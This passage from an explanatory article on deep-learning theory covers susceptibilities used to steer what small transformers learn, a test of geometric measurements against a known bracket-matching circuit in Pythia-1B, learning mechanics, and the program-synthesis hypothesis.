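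Geometry alone found when the changes happened, but the researchers needed measurements of attention heads and outputs to find out what had changed. They also describe the connection between Bayesian theory and stages of training as an analogy that nobody fully understands yet. Strictly, the learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one.

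### Steering training with susceptibilities

Wang and Murfet used a related measurement, the susceptibility, to control what a network learns. A susceptibility estimates how the freedom of one component's weights would change if a given token counted for slightly more in the training data. They measured it for all 16 attention heads of the same small transformer and many tokens, then looked for the strongest patterns in the resulting table. One pattern linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit.

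They retrained the network with the tokens in this pattern counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, using four random starts for each weighting. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With larger weights they formed earlier, and networks with the highest weighting often had three instead of the usual one or two.

In a second experiment, transformers judged whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in an invalid order. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that would raise the learning coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. They then trained 100 networks on each of three datasets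 and tested them on the omitted strings, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra strings that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| With extra strings that have almost equal counts | 49.7% |

The almost nested strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, as intended, and all 100 networks learned to compare counts. The other strings shifted training towards nesting. They were meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered both coefficients, the nesting solution's by more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method designed for tiny changes.

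This is good evidence that geometry can guide the choice of training data. However, the two rules give different answers on the omitted strings, so the experiment selected between functions as well as algorithms. Wang and Murfet identified each network's rule from its answers, and the induction experiment relied on earlier research to recognise the circuit.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) looks for structure without choosing a circuit in advance. It sorts tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and finds 510 interpretable groups. About half of them match features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into simpler components. The groups stayed coherent when the researchers used measurements from models with up to 1.4 billion weights. However, a group of similar tokens still falls far short of describing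 the steps that process them.

### A test against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared geometry directly with a circuit they had identified by other means. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, predicts the next closing bracket in nested strings such as "( [ ] )". By removing components and replacing parts of their outputs, they assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. For example, some components record which brackets are still open, and others read the type of the latest one. When they removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same size barely changed accuracy.

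The researchers then measured the geometry around every component at 154 points in training. At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated learning coefficient gave an order similar to ranking them by importance, with a correlation of 0.64. During training, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its importance, typically at 0.51. But most of that agreement came from trends across the whole model, because a component's curvature correlated almost as strongly, at 0.50, with the median importance of all components.

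Another measure, how sharply the predictions change when a component's output grows or shrinks slightly, tracked the component's own importance much more closely. Changes in the two had a correlation of 0.97. Changing the output slightly is almost a small version of removing the component, which makes the agreement less surprising. On natural text with brackets, for which the researchers hadn't identified a circuit, the correlation of 0.64 fell to 0.16.

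The experiment also raises doubts about earlier estimates in large models. With standard settings, the noisy steps changed each weight by several times its usual size, which altered the model's predictions, so such estimates don't describe the region immediately around the trained weights. When Ji and colleagues kept the weights close enough to their trained values to preserve the predictions, curvature accounted for nearly all of the learning-coefficient estimate, so the theory's main advantage over curvature had little effect in this model.

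Geometric measurements also failed to capture redundancy among attention heads. The eight heads in the first layer can replace one another, so removing all of them did far more harm than the separate removals combined. Changes in the heads' summed curvature tracked the sum of the separate effects but not the joint effect. Ji and colleagues state that geometric measurements alone can't identify which computation a change reflects. Researchers could use them to decide where and when to look for a circuit, which would be valuable in a model with thousands of components, but they would still have to intervene on the network to learn what the circuit does.

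### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a broader theory of training, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with mechanics in physics. It would predict overall quantities, such as a network's loss or sharpness, and how they change during training. One example is a conservation law. When gradient descent trains the one-neuron network with tiny steps, the quantity

w₁² − w₂²

stays constant. Training from (0.5, 0.5) must therefore end at (1, 1), while training from (10, 0) ends very close to (10, 0.1). The law follows from the fact that rescaling the two weights in opposite directions leaves the output unchanged, and similar laws hold approximately in much larger networks. It predicts the final weights and their sharpness, yet both runs end with the same algorithm.

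A critical 2026 review of the paper made this limitation its main objection. The reviewer argued that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so it would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning even if it succeeded on its own terms. The reviewer also found few practical uses so far, mainly rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as models grow, which researchers can also derive from simple models or by trial and error.

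Simon and colleagues don't claim to explain individual algorithms. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of circuits, to biology. They expect each field to need the other. Interpretability researchers would identify circuits, and learning mechanics would help explain how training produces them. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the theory deserves the paper's title than about what it can do.

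### The program-synthesis hypothesis

The program-synthesis hypothesis is a more ambitious proposal that does try to connect training with algorithms. It holds that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a solution built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent achieves something similar by other means.

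The direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from circuits such as those for modular addition and for recognising cars. It would also explain why the same network generalises from true labels but not from random ones, since only the true labels can be produced by a short program. A 2026 essay defending the hypothesis admits that researchers have found such clean circuits in only a few settings, but argues that poor tools may be the reason. When neuroscientists applied their usual methods to a microprocessor running video games, they couldn't work out how it functioned, although it was certainly running programs. Failed searches are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis, but this also makes it hard to refute.

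The essay's author identifies two missing pieces. One is a definition of a program that fits continuous weights. Suppose a network computes parity both with a lookup table T and with a running count C, and outputs the mixture

(1 − s)T + sC

As s goes from 0 to 1, the answers stay correct for every input, but the algorithm changes from a table to a count, and no value of s marks the switch. The grokking network poses the same problem because it contains parts of two algorithms for much of its training. One conjecture is that a solution will use the degenerate points studied in singular learning theory, where, for example, a neuron stops affecting the output and the network in effect becomes smaller.

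We also lack an explanation of how gradient descent finds simple programs without trying them all. The author speculates that related programs lie close together in weight space, so that training can build a complex program from simpler ones in small steps, but offers no proof. Any explanation must also cover cases where training fails to find a simple program, as with the skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained with SGD.
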